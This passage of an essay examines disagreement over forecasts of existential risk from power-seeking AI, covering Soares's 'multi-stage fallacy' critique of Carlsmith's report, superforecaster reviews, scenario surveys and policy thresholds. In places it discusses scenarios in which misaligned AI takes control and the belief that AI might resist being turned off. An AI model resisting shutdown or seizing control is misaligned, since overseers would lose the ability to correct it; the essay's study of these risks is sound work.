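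Soares made the most influential criticism in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, where he argues that multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives a low answer whatever the subject. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step a probability near 50%, so the product is about 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. This "multi-stage fallacy" occurs because people don't raise the later probabilities enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have already happened.

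An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose we don't know whether society will handle AI carelessly or carefully, and regard the two as equally likely. Each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance in the careless world and a 10% chance in the careful one. Taken alone, every step has a 50% chance, and someone who multiplies these gets 1.6%. But the correct answer is

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

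Once the first step has happened, we are probably in the careless world, so the second step has an 82% chance instead of 50%, and the later steps are even more likely.

Soares adds that one can apply the same method to survival. If humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture, and someone cautiously gives these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith replies that humanity might not need all three to survive. He also argues that some claims do require many things to happen, such as the claim that you will win the lottery and soon afterward be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He thinks the skill lies in working out how many separate steps an argument has.

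Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later had 21 superforecasters review the same report. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports that their median for the whole argument was 1%, but multiplying their medians for the six premises gives only about 0.2%. Soares would predict this gap, but it can also arise simply from multiplying medians. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 10% and 100%, another gives them 100% and 10%, and a third gives both 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%, but the median of the forecasters' overall estimates is 10%.

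The number of steps explains little of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith. Carlsmith also got about 5% from a three-step version, though he had tried to keep his answers consistent. Soares got 77% from three steps and 69% when he quickly filled in all six. Those two figures differ by 0.4 in log-odds, while 5% and 77% differ by 4.2. The rest of the gap comes from what they expect to happen. Soares thinks AI is unlikely to cause a trillion-dollar disaster without going on to kill everyone, and that governments would waste such a warning, as he believes they wasted the warning of COVID-19. Carlsmith found the comparison fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reactions to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

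Even so, Soares closed by stressing how much he and Carlsmith agree on, including "the overall framing of the problem". They work at different organisations and their estimates differ by 72 percentage points, so this is good evidence that researchers can share a framing and still reach very different estimates. It is weaker evidence that the framing is wrong, or that either of them adopted it to fit in.

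### Disagreement about how it would happen

Reviews of a single argument exaggerate how widely researchers share its assumptions, because they leave out people whose main worry is something else. The 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues found sharp disagreement over which scenario was most likely. The median respondent put a total of 50% on the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control or erodes human influence. About half of that respondent's concern was therefore about war, deliberate misuse and other scenarios, which Carlsmith's premises mostly don't cover.

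The respondents also didn't fall into obvious camps. When Rob Bensinger asked whether people who favoured one scenario also tended to favour another, Clarke reported only weak correlations. If researchers had copied a complete picture of the future from their own circle, some scenarios should have been strongly correlated. Clarke cautioned that the correlations might have been stronger if the survey hadn't told people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

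Some of this disagreement was probably guesswork. Respondents rated their confidence on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die), and the median was 2. The team had chosen the five scenarios because they were the most prominent in earlier discussions, and two came from the same essay by Paul Christiano. Respondents were mostly dividing their probability among scenarios that a few writers had popularized, though they gave a good deal of it to "something else".

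The definition of catastrophe is also less settled than the agreement between Thorstad and Kokotajlo suggests. Carlsmith gave his sixth premise 95%, though he admitted he hadn't thought about it very much. The superforecasters gave it 40%, and Aschenbrenner gave it 50% because AI systems that escaped correction might have values only subtly different from ours, or even better ones. Carlsmith was less inclined to defer to forecasters on this premise because he regards it as largely a matter of ethics.

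### People who refuse to give a number

No measure of spread can capture the most basic disagreement, because people who reject the question don't give estimates. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, told Scientific American that he doubts most people who answer such surveys analyze the risks carefully. He would rather see funding for research that assesses each risk and benefit. Some people are missing for other reasons. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work.

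Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the blog *AI as Normal Technology*, consider these probabilities too unreliable to guide policy. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes their view that forecasters have no special basis for their guesses, which are therefore no "more credible than yours or ours or anyone else's". Shendruk was responding to Evan Hubinger's figure of over 10%, and calls such a number "a hunch with a percent sign". Shendruk argues that averaging many such numbers just produces another baseless one.

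Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, accepts that AI poses serious risks and thinks people should warn about them, but without giving a figure. Gold argues that when someone with Hubinger's job title says 10%, the public assumes the number is based on expertise and evidence. Epidemiologists could study earlier outbreaks during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the people warning about AI have nothing comparable, and some have worked for less than a decade.

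These critics are right that the numbers aren't measurements. The 2022 tournament also supports them. People's accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to their long-term risk estimates, so we can't use their records to decide whose number to trust. But the numbers needn't be equally good. We can ask for the reasons behind Thorstad's 0.1% or Kokotajlo's 95%, which is harder to do with "serious risk". Gold's point about inexperience doesn't apply to veterans such as Geoffrey Hinton.

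The usual reply to people who refuse is that they rely on a number anyway. Carlsmith observes that our actions often express "bets" about the future even when we make no forecast. To see what a decision implies, let L be the loss if the catastrophe happens, C the cost of a safety measure, and r the share of the risk that it removes. The measure is worth its cost if

p × r × L > C, or p > C / (r × L)

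Suppose mandatory safety tests would cost 0.01% of L and remove a tenth of the risk. They are then worth having if the risk is above 0.1%. A government that accepts these figures but rejects the tests is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%, even if no minister has stated a probability.

This reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that refusing to give a number avoids the problem. But a decision shows only whether someone puts the risk above or below a threshold. A person who thinks the risk could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50% can support the tests without choosing a figure within that range. Narayanan and Kapoor can also consistently favour measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were zero, such as those that prevent fraud or cyberattacks.

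### Different numbers and the same policy

Some sceptical forecasters have said that a 1% risk and a 25% risk call for the same policy. The formula shows when they are right. The costs and effects in this table are invented.

| Measure | Cost as a share of L | Share of the risk removed | Worth it if the risk is above | Someone at 1% | Someone at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety tests | 0.01% | 10% | 0.1% | in favour | in favour |
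| A long worldwide halt | 5% | 50% | 10% | against | in favour |

Two people agree on a measure whenever their estimates fall on the same side of its threshold, however far apart those estimates are. Because an existential catastrophe would destroy so much, the thresholds are very low for measures that require only small sacrifices. Everyone who gave an estimate at the February 2026 summit would support these tests, since the lowest answer was 5%. Differences between estimates matter for measures that require large sacrifices, such as the halt, which would divide the same group.

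People can also agree on a policy without agreeing on how well it works. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% may think safety research removes a hundredth of the risk, and someone who puts it at 2% may think the research removes half. Both expect the research to lower the chance by about one percentage point, so both would spend about the same on it.

The spread of estimates is a poor guide to how independently researchers choose what to work on. Suppose everyone in the field works on making a single powerful system safe because their colleagues do. Their estimates could still run from 2% to 90%, and none of those estimates would be a reason to reconsider, because the work looks worthwhile across the whole range. If Garfinkel is right that the danger may come from many interacting systems, the shared choice of research would be a more serious mistake than any error in the estimates.

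### Common knowledge or conformity

Every field has shared assumptions. Geologists agree that continents move, but few would call this conformity, because geologists can point to evidence that would persuade an outsider. Asking whether people can give reasons for an assumption is therefore a better test of conformity than asking whether they share it. The test is imperfect, because people can learn the reasons from their group along with the conclusion.

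Giving a probability is mostly a convention, like measuring in metres. Carlsmith defends it as a way to make disagreement more productive, and superforecasters with no stake in AI safety use it too. The convention does affect who joins the field, because people who find such numbers meaningless are unlikely to feel comfortable where they are discussed constantly. The field could therefore agree on the convention without anyone having given in to pressure.

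The belief that advanced AI might resist control is closer to a finding. Almost all of the few safety researchers in Field's survey rejected the claim that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. People can also state the argument and dispute it, as the reviewers did. Thorstad wanted a stronger positive case that AI would seek power, and Garfinkel doubted the version in the report. Conformity alone is less likely to sustain an assumption that the field publishes, sends to critics and defends in detail. But Open Philanthropy chose most of the critics, and people who think the idea is absurd seldom spend weeks reviewing it.

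The sixth premise looks more like an unexamined assumption. Its author had given it little thought, and six of the twelve reviewers gave it a probability of 90% or more. The superforecasters, who mostly came from outside the field, put it below 50%. They may simply have different values, but they disagreed most strongly with the premise the author had worked on least, so it is a good place to look for beliefs that people have absorbed without checking.

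Another warning sign is when people keep a conclusion after their original reasons for it have weakened. Carlsmith notes that several writers, including Garfinkel and Richard Ngo, have suggested that the arguments for AI risk have shifted over the years. He sees some of this, but thinks the basic idea has stayed the same. Most of Clarke and colleagues' respondents had become less worried about a single hostile system since joining the field, but still worked on AI risk. They may have found better reasons, or decided that other dangers would come first. They may also have stayed because their friends and careers were there. Carlsmith acknowledges that the people he talks to most are heavily selected for being concerned about AI, and he expects this to distort his thinking in ways he can't fully correct.

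Researchers could test how much of the framing people would produce on their own by asking newcomers, before they read any of the standard works, to write down how AI might cause a catastrophe and what would have to happen first. Experts from other fields could do the same. If both groups often arrived at something like Carlsmith's premises, the breakdown would probably reflect the problem itself. If only people who had read the literature did, that would show they had learned the framing from it, and the next step would be to see whether they could defend it against the chains of events the others had written.
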